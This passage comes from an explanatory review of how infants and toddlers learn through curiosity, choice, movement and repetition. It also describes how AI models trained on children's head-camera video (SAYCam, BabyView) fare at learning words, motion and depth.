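Later studies give some support. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment by Sim and Xu in which 13-month-olds saw someone draw balls, apparently at random, from two boxes of many colours. One box gave balls of only one colour, and infants later spent more time reaching into it. *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2017) extended the learning result to older children and new words. The Lab for Child Development's *Surprise-Induced Learning* lists a 2025 study in which infants learned more after people behaved unexpectedly.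 Both studies of learning come from Feigenson's laboratory, while Sim and Xu worked independently.

Other researchers question what infants' reactions to impossible events mean. Pupils widen with surprise, but *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* measured the pupils of infants aged nine to ten months and found no clear general response to such events. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, developmental psychologists still disagree about whether infants look longer because an event is impossible or because it looks different. *ManyBabies 5*, the plan for a large study of infants' looking, says the causes of their visual preferences are poorly understood. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) review these criticisms in *The violation of expectation paradigm* but conclude that surprise leads infants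 to revise their understanding of the world. Stahl and Feigenson avoided part of the problem by giving every infant the same viewing time, but they too inferred learning from where infants looked.

### Exploring when the evidence is unclear

Children can also explore because what they have seen is ambiguous. In *Serious Fun* (2007), Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschool children a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. Some children saw the levers go down together and both toys appear, so they could not tell which lever raised which toy. Others saw the levers work one at a time. The children could then play with this box or a new one. Those who had seen the levers work separately mostly went to the new box, while those who had seen them work together spent more of their time on the old one.

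If novelty alone had guided the children, both groups would have gone to the new box. If each toy is raised by only one lever, there are four possible arrangements, and pressing a single lever identifies the right one because each arrangement gives a different result: one toy, the other, both or neither. The old box therefore offered two bits of information for one press. But a child can press a lever without planning an experiment, so the result shows that ambiguity attracts children, not necessarily that they design good tests.

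Exploration can also do harm, as when a child touches a hot pan. Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik studied this in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (2022). Players chose whether to try objects that could win or lose them stars, and could learn what an object did only by trying it. For example, if only red striped blocks lose stars, a player who tries one may decide to avoid everything striped and never find out that blue striped blocks are safe.

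Adults tended to fall into the trap, while children kept trying objects that seemed bad. The children gave up more reward but learned the true rule better. Their willingness to give up reward for information could partly explain why they learn so much from their surroundings. This strategy suits someone whose parents bear most of the consequences, but it would be dangerous for an adult choosing which wild mushrooms to eat.

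### Learning what they point at

By about age one, infants can ask for information by pointing. *Who Leads and Who Follows?* summarises evidence that 12-month-olds point more when an adult responds with something new about the object, and that 16-month-olds point more for an adult who seems to know what things are called.

Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014), in *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn*, tested whether infants learn more about objects they choose. An experimenter held up two unfamiliar objects until a 16-month-old pointed at one, then showed what one of them was for, such as brushing hair. Half the time, the experimenter demonstrated the object the infant had not chosen. Ten minutes later, the 16 infants copied 13 of the 32 actions they had seen on chosen objects (40.6%) and 4 of the 32 they had seen on the others (12.5%).

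Begus and colleagues tested two new groups of 17 to check whether the infants had learned less about the other objects because the experimenter had ignored their pointing. One group always saw a demonstration of the object they had pointed at, and the other saw single objects with no choice. The first group copied 26.0% of the actions and the second 12.2%, which suggests that responding to the infants' pointing had helped them. The difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.039). A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

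The demonstrations were equally long, and infants watched them about equally closely, at 99% and 97% of the time in the first experiment. Infants therefore received much the same information in both cases but learned more when it was about the object they wanted. They may have been more motivated after making a choice, or more interested in that object. In either case, the benefit came from the infant's state at the time. A machine trained on a recording of the lesson would not get this benefit unless it also learned more from answers to its own questions.

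### Giving one person's choices to another

Choosing could help because it produces better examples, or because learners make better use of examples they have chosen. A yoked control separates these explanations by giving a second learner exactly the experience that the first one chose. Richard Held and Alan Hein used this design with kittens in 1963. If the chooser learns more than the yoked partner, the difference can't come from the examples, because they are the same.

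*Human Active Learning* (Castro, Kalish and colleagues, 2008) began with the simpler comparison, between adults who chose their examples and adults who received random ones, on a version of the cup problem. Those who chose learned faster and better, but Castro and colleagues note on their poster that choosing helped people less than it helps computer programs. So adults ask useful questions but not the best ones, even on a problem where repeated halving is close to ideal.

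In Markant and Gureckis's *Is it better to select or to receive?* (2014), adults learned to predict which of two channels an antenna would receive. The antennas varied in size and angle. Some people designed the antennas they wanted to test, while their yoked partners watched the same antennas in the same order. Those who chose learned better than their partners when the channel depended on one feature alone, but not when it depended on size and angle together. MacDonald and Frank later replicated the advantage of choosing in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*

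People learn less from a partner's examples than the partner did, although an ideal learner with the same starting assumptions would learn just as much. Markant and Gureckis attribute this difference to the theory each person has in mind. Someone who suspects that size matters will design antennas that test size, but a partner who sees them while wondering about the angle needs different examples.

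The same habit can also mislead the learner. Suppose antennas' sizes and angles are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an antenna receives channel 1 when the two add up to more than 1. A learner who thinks only size matters keeps the angle at 0.5 and repeatedly halves the range of sizes to find where the channel changes. After ten tests, the learner has found a sharp boundary at a size of 0.5, and every result fits the theory. Yet the theory gives the wrong channel for a quarter of all antennas. A learner who saw ten random antennas instead would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one that contradicted it.

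Those ten tests are also of little use to a partner who already suspects that both features matter, because they locate the boundary at one angle and don't show how it moves when the angle changes. A program that learns from recordings of a child's life is in the same position as this partner.

Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, list several ways in which control over one's own experience can help. Learners can concentrate on what they don't yet know, discover things that they couldn't by watching, and remember the material better. A partner who is given the same data gets the discoveries but not the better memory, and benefits from the concentration only if they have the same gaps in knowledge.

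### Machines that choose what to learn from

Engineers usually choose what an AI model learns from and in what order. Dupoux and colleagues (2026) propose a machine that would make these choices itself. It has three parts, which they call Systems A, B and M.

System A learns by observation, using self-supervised learning. It can absorb enormous amounts of data, but it cannot choose what data to get next and has difficulty telling causes from coincidences. System B learns by action, trying things and adjusting according to the reward. It can find solutions that nobody has shown it, but it is sample-inefficient and needs a clear definition of success.

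System A can predict what an action will do, so System B can plan without trying every action. System A can also supply a curiosity reward, such as its own prediction error. System B can in turn move a camera or a hand to collect data that would improve System A's predictions.

System M, the controller, receives a few summary signals but no raw images or movements. Some of these signals come from the learner's own state, such as uncertainty or prediction error. Others are bodily signals such as pain, or events that evolution has marked as important, such as another person's direct gaze. System M uses them to control which part of the learner receives which data, and whether that part learns or acts. For example, high uncertainty could start a period of exploration, and sleep could cut off the senses while the machine replays its memories. Dupoux and colleagues suggest fixing System M's rules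 in advance, as if by evolution, while Systems A and B learn.

Dupoux and colleagues call their proposal a blueprint and have not built it. Some of the pieces work in limited settings. Game-playing programs learn to predict a game and plan with those predictions well enough to beat people, and researchers have used curiosity rewards in video games, though much less in robots. The evidence from infants is less secure than the proposal implies. Dupoux and colleagues cite Kidd and colleagues' experiment as a sign that infants create a curriculum that optimises their learning, but the experiment measured only where infants looked, not how much they learned.

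The three parts also depend on each other from the start. System A needs the data that System B collects, System B needs System A to make sense of what it perceives, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues propose to find good starting points by imitating evolution, with one optimisation process across generations and another within each learner's lifetime. This could produce a machine that learns from little data, but the search would need a great deal of computation.

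Some benchmarks now test how well a machine chooses its actions. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026, the player must discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by acting, without instructions. To score each level, the foundation divides the number of actions people need on their first attempt by the number the system takes and squares the result, so a system that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%. A system that tries everything until something works therefore scores very low, even if it finishes the game.

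Each action in such a game tests how the environment responds, so the action count measures how much the player learns from each test. The count also reflects the priors that people and models bring to the game. It leaves out the computation between actions, when a system may consider thousands of possible moves before making one. A system could therefore match people's sample efficiency in these games while using far more computation.

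## Does having a body give a child better data?

Young children make most of their choices by turning, reaching and walking, and psychologists disagree about what the body adds to learning. Embodied learning is learning from experience that the learner's own movement and senses produce. One claim is that it works because movement changes which data reach the child. A toddler who picks up a cup, for example, sees it close up and from several sides. A stronger claim is that the child must do the moving, so a child who received the same sights and sounds without acting would learn less, or nothing.

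If the stronger claim is right, it is another reason to expect a machine to learn less from recordings of a child's life than the child did.

### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

Held and Hein's 1963 experiment is the best-known test of the claim that a learner must act. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark and put each pair in a lit drum with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten, in a harness, walked around a central post. The other sat in a small carriage on the far side of the post, and bars and chains moved the carriage whenever the first kitten walked or turned. Both kittens therefore saw the stripes go past in much the same way.

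Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface directly beneath one half and far below the other. A kitten that can judge depth steps down onto the shallow side. The kittens that had walked did so on all 12 attempts, while those that had ridden chose the two sides about equally often. When an experimenter lowered the riders towards a table, they also failed to stretch out their paws. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the riders passed both tests.

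The riders might have failed only because they were frightened or unused to walking. Hein and colleagues tested this in 1970 by letting each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. Each kitten later avoided the deep side with its "walking" eye but not with its "riding" eye.

Held proposed that a kitten learns how its own movements change what it sees. When its brain sends the command to step forward, the view changes in a particular way, and after many steps the kitten can predict the change from the command. The riding kitten sees the view change but has sent no command to match it with. On this account, the two kittens saw the same images but received different data, because the walking kitten also had its own commands and the feeling of its legs moving. The experiment therefore can't show whether a passive learner would have succeeded if it had received those signals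 too.

Held's team found a similar pattern in adults wearing prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but people pushed in a wheelchair did not. People who steered the wheelchair also failed to adapt, so control over the route was not enough. Held concluded that people must practise the movement they are trying to correct.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results. Several found that people adapted equally well when someone else moved them, and two found that people could adapt without moving at all. In 1988 Walk and colleagues proposed that the riding kittens had paid less attention. Some of their kittens could not walk but watched toy cars race around a track, while others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one. Kittens with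 similar light but less to hold their attention did not. So kittens can learn about depth without walking, although these kittens could still move their heads and choose where to look.

Infants may also learn more from handling things than from watching them. *The sticky mittens paradigm* reviews experiments in which special mittens let babies pick up toys before they can grasp. It cites evidence that six-month-olds got better at imagining an object turning after handling it, but not after only watching it. Handling also adds information from touch, though, so this comparison does not hold the data equal either.

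### Crawling and the fear of heights

Before about nine months, infants seem fascinated by a visual cliff rather than afraid of it, according to APS's *How Do Babies Learn to Be Wary of Heights?*. The psychologist Joseph Campos and colleagues argued in *Early Experience and Emotional Development* (1992) that infants become wary by moving around, not just by getting older. Among infants of the same age, those who had moved around by themselves were warier. Infants who had moved only in a wheeled walker were also wary. The researchers also followed one boy with an orthopaedic disability, who showed no wariness as long as he could not move around. How long infants had been crawling predicted whether they avoided the drop, regardless of when they had started, but their age did not.

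Infants who crawl early might also differ from others in some other way, so a randomized trial is stronger evidence than a comparison of crawlers with non-crawlers. In *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights*, Audun Dahl, Campos and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned infants who could not yet crawl either to drive a small powered cart or to get no driving practice. The drivers became warier of heights than the controls. They also became more sensitive to visual proprioception, the sense of one's own movement that comes from seeing the surroundings flow past, and this sensitivity statistically accounted for the link between moving around and wariness. A drop-off removes the nearby surfaces that provide most of this flow, so an infant who relies on them may feel unsteady at the edge. The trial had no third group riding the same routes as passengers, so it can't show whether the infants had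 to control the cart or only had to see the room go by.

Some of what infants learn in this way also does not carry over from crawling to walking. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda (2014), in *The Costs and Benefits of Development*, report that experienced crawlers aged 12 months can judge to within a centimetre which drops they can manage. New walkers of the same age step over the edge of a 90-centimetre drop on half of their attempts, and an experimenter has to catch them. When experimenters put new walkers on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope, about half the time the infants stood up, walked over the edge and fell.

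These infants seem to have learned what they could do on hands and knees, and then had to learn again on two feet. If crawling had given them a general fear of heights, it should still have stopped them once they could walk. Practice may be hard to replace for a skill like this because the right answer depends on the learner's own body, unlike the meaning of a word such as "cup".

### What walking adds

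Children also need a great deal of practice to learn to walk. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months, who averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour of free play. APS's *Mini marathons* gives the sample as more than 130 infants in a laboratory playroom and another 15 at home. It puts the daily total at 14,208 steps and 102 falls, which equals six hours of play at the average rate. Over a month, that makes about 426,000 steps and 3,000 falls. So although children need few words to learn language, they learn to walk from a lot of data, which they produce themselves by walking in short bursts along constantly changing paths.

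Walking then changes what other input the child receives. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda compare experienced crawlers with walkers of the same age (12 or 13 months), nearly all of whom had just started to walk.

| Per hour | Crawlers | Walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 636 | 1,456 |
| Distance | 100 m | 297 m |
| Falls | 17 | 32 |
| Trips to distant objects | 4 | 12 |
| Times carrying an object | 6 | 43 |

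A crawling infant sees mainly the floor in front of its hands, while a walking infant sees the whole room, including its mother's face. When a crawler holds up a toy, its mother tends to name it or say thank you, but when a walker brings one over, she is more likely to say what to do with it, such as "Read the book." Crawlers rarely carried a toy over, but when they did, mothers answered them as they answered walkers, so the child's action seems to prompt the reply. These comparisons are not randomized trials, and infants who walk early may be ahead in other ways.

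### From faces to hands

Small cameras worn on children's heads record roughly what the children see. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, analysed more than 72,000 images from 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months. Faces were in view for 15 minutes of each waking hour for the youngest infants and 5 minutes for the oldest. The faces belonged to only a few people and were usually close, with both eyes showing.

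According to *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, other people appear in the images just as often at two years as at birth, but one- and two-year-olds mostly see those people's hands. In more than 85% of the images with hands, the hands are holding or moving an object. The review *What have we learned about infant visual attention* attributes the shift from faces to hands largely to the infant's growing control of posture and movement. A young baby lies in someone's arms and looks up at a face, while an older one sits or walks and looks at what people are doing.

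So a child's body orders the child's training material, as a curriculum would, without anyone planning it. The order is well documented, but these camera studies recorded only what infants saw, so they can't show that the order helps children learn.

### A few objects, seen again and again

A child's view is also very repetitive. Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *Real-world visual statistics and infants' first-learned object names*, collected head-camera video of 147 mealtimes from eight infants aged about nine months. They took one image every five seconds, 5,775 in all, and had adults list the objects in each. The adults named 745 kinds of object. Seven of these made up a third of everything listed, while over three-quarters appeared in 25 images or fewer. The 15 most common, including tables, shirts, chairs, bowls and cups, all have names that at least half of 16-month-olds understand.

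This skew could make it easier to work out what a word means. The typical image contained eight kinds of object, so an infant who hears "bowl" and guesses at random has a one-in-eight chance of being right. If the bowl is one of only two objects the infant knows well from hundreds of earlier meals, and the infant ignores the rest, the chance rises to one in two. The next time the infant hears "bowl", the other familiar object may be missing, which would settle the question. An infant who considered all eight objects would have to remember many more possibilities between meals. Clerkin and colleagues suggest that repetition also helps infants recognise an object when it is half hidden or seen from an odd angle.

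Repetition does not help every learner. Clerkin and colleagues note that skewed data make it harder for some computer models, and for adults, to match words with objects. Infants may benefit because their memory and attention are weak. If so, the same data would be less useful to a learner without those limits.

Clerkin, Yu and Smith found in *Learning Object Names from Visual Pervasiveness* that infants rarely heard the names of the objects they saw most, and that how often an object was in view did not predict how often anyone named it. This counts against the idea that children learn names like "table" and "cup" early because parents talk more about those objects. *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning* (2022) extended the finding to 14 infants and 87 mealtimes. Objects from 40 early-learned categories were in view constantly, but each one appeared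 together with its name at only a few meals.

Infants may therefore learn to recognise a cup from thousands of unlabelled views, and then need to hear its name only a few times. They would then resemble the learner in active-learning theory that sees many examples but needs labels for only a few.

### The toy in the toddler's hand

Older toddlers can clear away some of the clutter themselves. Yu and Smith (2012), in *Embodied attention and word learning by toddlers*, put head cameras on six parents and their infants, aged about 18 months, while they played with nine unfamiliar toys, three at a time. The parents had a list of made-up names for the toys but did not know the researchers would test the infants on the names afterwards.

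One toy dominated the view in more than 60% of the infants' images, compared with 12% of their parents'. A toy dominated if it filled at least 3% of the image and looked bigger than the other toys combined. Toddlers have short arms, so anything they hold is close to their eyes. By a stricter measure, the dominant toy was in the infant's hands 52% of the time and in the parent's 20%.

In the test, an experimenter showed three toys, named one, and recorded where the infant looked. The experimenter tested each name twice, and an infant had to get it right both times to pass. Infants passed on an average of 5.5 of the nine names, compared with about one expected from random looking. They had heard each name only about five times, and they had heard the names they learned less often than the others, 4.5 times compared with 6.5. The size of the toy in the infant's view mattered more. When parents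 said a name that the infant went on to learn, the toy filled 6.3% of the image on average, compared with 3.9% for names the infant didn't learn.

In *A bottom-up view of toddler word learning*, Pereira, Smith and Yu (2013) found that toddlers learned names they heard when their view was uncluttered. The named toy had usually begun to stand out in the child's view about three seconds before the parent spoke, so parents were often naming a toy the child had already picked up.

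Yu and Smith point out that their data are correlational. Toddlers pick up toys that interest them, and interest alone might explain why they learned the names. It might also explain why infants in other experiments learned more about objects they had pointed at. The toddlers were tested right after play, so the study did not measure how long they remembered the names. Even so, it shows how having a body could improve a child's data. A child who holds a toy close hears its name with one obvious candidate in view, while a camera across the room would have recorded three candidates.

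### Children born blind

Children born blind never get these views. They still learn to talk, and studies of their language show roughly how much sight helps.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied three blind children for *Language and Experience* (1985). The children began to talk some months late, but by about the age of three their language was similar to that of sighted children. One of them, Kelli, had worked out her own meaning for "look". When an experimenter told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, while sighted children in blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. When told she could touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it, and when told she could look, she felt it all over.

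Larger samples show a similar pattern. *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) compared parents' reports on 40 blind children, aged two on average, with reports on more than 6,000 sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind in the number of words they said, with wide variation, but they said much the same kinds of words.

This delay gives a rough estimate of how much less speech children need to hear because they can see. If a blind child of 24 months has the vocabulary of a sighted child of 18 months, and both hear speech at the same rate, the blind child has needed to hear about a third more words. Even the smallest estimates of the data gap are far larger than that, so sight alone can't account for much of it. The estimate covers only sight, not grounding as a whole, because blind children can link words to things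 in other ways, such as touch.

Blind adults also know fine distinctions between visual words. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, including "peek" and "stare". The two groups largely agreed. As with the appearance of animals, blind people must have learned most of this from what others say.

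Sight matters more for guiding movement. *Impact of Congenital Visual Impairment on Early‐Life Exploration* reports that visually impaired children in their first six years took longer than sighted children to pick up small balls. This fits the kitten experiments, which tested how animals use sight to guide their steps, not what they knew about the world.

### Children who cannot walk

Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that weakens the muscles but leaves the senses, and usually the intellect, intact. Children with the intermediate form, type II, learn to sit but never walk unaided. They miss most of the experience other toddlers get from moving around, so if that experience were necessary for language, they should be late to talk.

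The few studies of children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that limits movement, suggest that they learn language early. *Toddling into language* (Sieratzki and Woll, 2002) described precocious language in very young children with the disease, and Bénony and Bénony (2005) described early language acquisition in 12 children with type II, aged three and four. The samples are small, and parents who spend more time beside a child may also talk to the child more. A child who can't fetch a toy also has a strong reason to learn to ask for it. Type I, the most severe form, is a poor test because it also weakens the muscles for breathing and swallowing, which can delay speech regardless of how much the child understands.

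Children don't have to move through the world to learn language, but movement does modestly improve their data. Toddlers who hold and carry things get clearer examples of what words mean, while children who can't do this, or can't see the result, become fluent by other routes. For example, someone else can put a toy in front of a child who can't walk to it. All of these children still have some working senses, some movement and people who talk to them, so their success doesn't show how well a learner with no body would do.

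## What do machines learn from a child's own video?

If the quality of children's experience explains why they need so few words, a machine given the same experience should also learn a lot from it. Researchers can test this by training a model on head-camera recordings, which capture much of what the child sees and hears but not what the child touches or intends.

Most of this work uses two sets of recordings, SAYCam and BabyView. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) contains about 500 hours of video from three children, who wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The 2025 release of BabyView contains 868 hours from 34 children, most of it filmed by families at home. *The BabyView dataset* (2024) explains that such recordings are needed because AI models usually learn from images taken from an adult's point of view, which is very different from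 a child's.

### Learning words from 61 hours

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses 61 hours of SAYCam video, which cover about 1% of one child's waking hours between 6 and 25 months of age. The video yielded 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

Their model learned by contrast. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made a frame's list more similar to that of the utterance that went with it, and less similar to those of other utterances. For frame i, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

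loss = −ln( e^(s(i,i)/τ) / Σ e^(s(i,j)/τ) ), summed over all the utterances j in the batch

Here s(i,j) is the similarity between frame i and utterance j, and τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. A matching formula gives the loss for each utterance. Suppose a frame showing a ball has a similarity of 0.5 with its own utterance, "throw the ball", and 0.3 with each of three others. If τ is 0.07, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.85 and the loss is 0.16. Before training, when all four similarities are about equal, the fraction is about 0.25 and the loss is about 1.39.

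The model learns little from one pair of frame and utterance, because the frame may show a sofa as well as a ball, and the utterance contains "throw" as well as "ball". But over many pairs, the frames that go with "ball" have balls in common. The image network had already learned from the child's video without words, and it stayed almost entirely fixed at this stage.

To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four images, and counted it right if the correct image had the highest similarity to the word. On 22 common words, with frames from the child's own video, it scored 61.6%, where guessing would score 25%. A copy trained on randomly paired words and images scored 26.7%, so the model had learned from which words and images occurred together. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%.

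The model did much worse on unfamiliar images. On 64 words tested with photographs of single objects on a white background, it scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%. The two models' near-tie on the child's own video is therefore due more to that test, in which even CLIP struggled with ambiguous categories such as "hand", than to how much a model can learn from 61 hours of video.

The first test also used frames from the same videos as the training data. The model worked from written transcripts, so it didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound. It went through its data many times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. In Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, outside researchers said that the study covered only nouns for physical things and did not prove that children learn words this way. Vong's co-author Brenden Lake added that the words that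 were easy for the model were not the ones children learn first.

### Three children instead of one

In 2024, only part of one child's video had transcripts. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, transcribed the rest with speech recognition software. This gave them 266,000 utterances from all three SAYCam children, about seven times as many as before. They then trained a separate model on each child's recordings.

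In a 2025 preprint of the study, Vong and Lake used frames from each child's own video in a new test of 41 words. The models for two children, S and Y, scored 51% and 49%, and the best model for the third, A, scored 43%. All three did better than chance, so the 2024 result did not depend on one unusual child. After watching some of the videos, the researchers suggested that A's model learned less because A's parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. All three children had a primary caregiver who was a psychologist, so other families may differ more.

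Vong and Lake also checked whether the original model had only memorised familiar scenes. They trained a model on S's other videos, none of which had supplied test frames, and it still scored 57.1% on the original 22 words. This was about the same as the 56.9% for a model trained on automatic transcripts of the original videos. Training on all of S's video, about three and a half times as much data as in 2024, raised the score only to 63.2%. A more complex language network did not improve the results.

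This test may have been unable to show much benefit from more data, since CLIP scored only 66.7% on it. Another possible reason is that S's additional videos showed much the same rooms, toys and people as the earlier ones.

### Speech that doesn't match the picture

A harder test gave much worse results. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained two kinds of model on BabyView. One was contrastive, like Vong's, and the other, based on LLaVA, learned to produce the utterance that went with a frame. The test covered rare and common nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. The contrastive model scored 53.6% and the LLaVA model 50.5%, while larger models trained on web data scored between 79% and 93%.

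This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Vong's model got about half the way from guessing to a perfect score on the child's own video, but only 13% of the way on the white-background photographs. Lin's contrastive model got 7% of the way on a test that also used images unlike its training video. So a model trained on a child's recordings can connect common words with familiar scenes, but it has trouble applying those words to other kinds of images.

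Lin and colleagues think the main problem is that people seldom talk about what the child is looking at. They used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched its frame, then compared the scores for real pairs with those for randomly shuffled pairs. Their measure is 0 if the two sets of scores look the same and 1 if they don't overlap. BabyView scored 0.012, instructional videos 0.193 and captioned photographs 0.916. CLIP learned from captions, so it may miss connections that a child would notice, as when a parent says "all gone" over an empty bowl.

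They then tested the effect of mismatches directly by giving some of the photographs the wrong captions:

| Training data for the contrastive model | Score (guessing = 50%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs, all captions correct | 66.5% |
| Photographs, 50% of captions shuffled | 64.6% |
| Photographs, 75% of captions shuffled | 61.2% |
| Photographs, all captions shuffled | 48.8% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% |
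| BabyView | 53.6% |

The model learned even when three-quarters of the photo captions were shuffled, but it did worse on BabyView than it did with those shuffled captions. Mismatched speech may not be the only reason, since the photographs are also clearer than frames from a moving head camera, and their captions are twice as long as the average BabyView utterance.

Lin and colleagues suggest that a better model could use cues such as where people are looking or pointing, and the fact that speech often refers to something that has just happened or is about to happen. They have set up a public challenge in which entrants may train only on BabyView and may not use any part of a model trained on other data. If an entry comes much closer to matching the web-trained models, they will take that as evidence that the main obstacle is the algorithm, not the amount of data.

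### Predicting the next moment

A better method has already made a large difference for vision without words. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) built ZWM, a model trained on BabyView's 868 hours of video, about three months of a child's waking life.

ZWM learns by predicting one video frame from another taken 0.15 to 0.45 seconds apart. Each frame is divided into 1,024 square patches. The model receives the whole first frame but only a random 10% of the second, about 102 patches, and predicts the rest. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels.

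The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the model mainly needs the 102 patches to work out what has moved. If one patch shows the edge of a cup slightly further left than in the first frame, the rest of the cup has probably moved left too. Aw and colleagues found that revealing 1% of the patches reduced the error on the hidden patches by 65%, and revealing 10% reduced it by 90%.

After training, they got other information out of ZWM by making a small change to its input and seeing how the prediction changed. They did this without further training or labelled examples:

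- **Motion.** To find where a point on a cup goes, they add a white dot to it in the first frame. The model makes one prediction with the dot and one without it. The two differ most at the place the point has moved to.
- **Depth.** They give the model two images taken at the same moment from slightly different positions, like the views from a person's two eyes, and follow a point from one to the other in the same way. Near things shift more than distant ones, so the point that shifts more is closer.
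- **Object boundaries.** They take one patch of a cup, place it a little further along in the second frame, and let the model predict everything else. It moves the rest of the cup along with the patch but leaves the table where it was. The parts that move together make up the object. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

In the boundary test, the model also receives the corners of the image unchanged, to indicate that the camera is still. Otherwise it might treat the moved patch as a sign that the camera had turned, and shift the whole scene.

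### The same video, different methods

Aw and colleagues compared ZWM with two of Meta's models, which they also trained on BabyView. DINOv3 learns to describe different views of the same image consistently. V-JEPA2 learns to predict a summary of each hidden part of a video rather than its pixels. Neither has a built-in way to output motion or depth, so the researchers found matching points by comparing the models' internal descriptions of each patch. They also used this method on ZWM, to separate the effect of its training from the effect of its own way of getting answers.

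| Test | ZWM, own method | ZWM, matching method | DINOv3 | V-JEPA2 | ZWM trained on about 7,000 hours of varied video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion: points located correctly | 62% | 53% | 35% | 22% | 71% |
| Depth: pairs ordered correctly | 94% | 87% | 73% | 68% | 98% |
| Object boundaries: overlap with the true outline (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The motion score is an average over five levels of strictness, from within 1 pixel to within 16 pixels. The depth test had only about 100 pairs of points for most models, so differences of a few percentage points on that test may be due to chance.

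On motion, the choice of method mattered more than the amount of video. Methods trained on the same 868 hours scored from 22% to 62%, while training ZWM on about eight times as much video, with far more variety, added only nine points. ZWM also came close to specialised programs trained on labelled examples of motion, three of which scored between 58% and 63% when given the same two frames.

ZWM had a much smaller advantage on object boundaries. DINOv3 did better than ZWM when both used the matching method, and scored 0.52 when given images with four times as many pixels. The tests also favour ZWM because they leave out what the other models are good at. With a simple classifier trained on labelled images, the V-JEPA2 model trained on BabyView sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 53% accuracy. Aw and colleagues did not test whether ZWM can recognise categories or learn words.

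The clearest evidence that ZWM's method matters comes from a second copy that Aw and colleagues trained on the same video with the same network. The only change was that they hid 45% of each frame in a pair, instead of 90% of the second frame alone. Both versions saw the same total amount of the two frames, but the copy scored 48% rather than 62% on motion, 74% rather than 94% on depth, and 0.21 rather than 0.50 on boundaries.

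They also tested whether the models could predict what happens when a hand moves an object, for example that pushing one object into another makes the second one move. ZWM got about 95% right. V-JEPA2 got 96% right after its usual training but only 37% after training on BabyView. The researchers scored ZWM on predicted pixels and V-JEPA2 on predicted summaries, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable, but V-JEPA2's drop shows that it learned much less about these interactions from the children's video than from its usual training data. The test is lenient, since a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting image.

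When trained on 132 hours of video from one child aged 9 to 30 months, about two weeks of waking life, ZWM performed about as well on most tasks as when it was trained on video from all 34 children. So it didn't need video from many homes to learn about motion and depth, which work in much the same way in every home. Learning words may require more variety, since a child who has seen only one kind of cup may not recognise another.

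Some of ZWM's ability comes from the procedures its designers wrote for finding motion, depth and boundaries. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into the brain, which would make them part of a child's prior. ZWM also trains only on pairs of frames less than half a second apart, so it can't learn that a toy still exists behind a cushion. The researchers did not compare ZWM with children on the same tests, and instead used programs trained on labelled data as a stand-in for human ability.

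### Whose view, and in what order?

Researchers can also keep the method the same and change the video. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) trained the same model on recordings of parents and infants playing together, using either the infant's view or the parent's. After 200 instances of someone naming a toy, the model trained on the infants' view scored 16.1% and the one trained on the parents' view 8.3%. More data helped the infant-view model but not the parent-view one. Yu and Smith's data on toddlers' close-up views were only correlational, whereas this comparison changed only the view.

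Where a child looks also affects how well a model learns. In *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2026) recorded toddlers' eye movements and trained models on the part of the view around where the toddlers were looking. A model could learn to represent objects well from a few minutes of this video, and models trained on simulated alternatives to the toddlers' gaze did worse.

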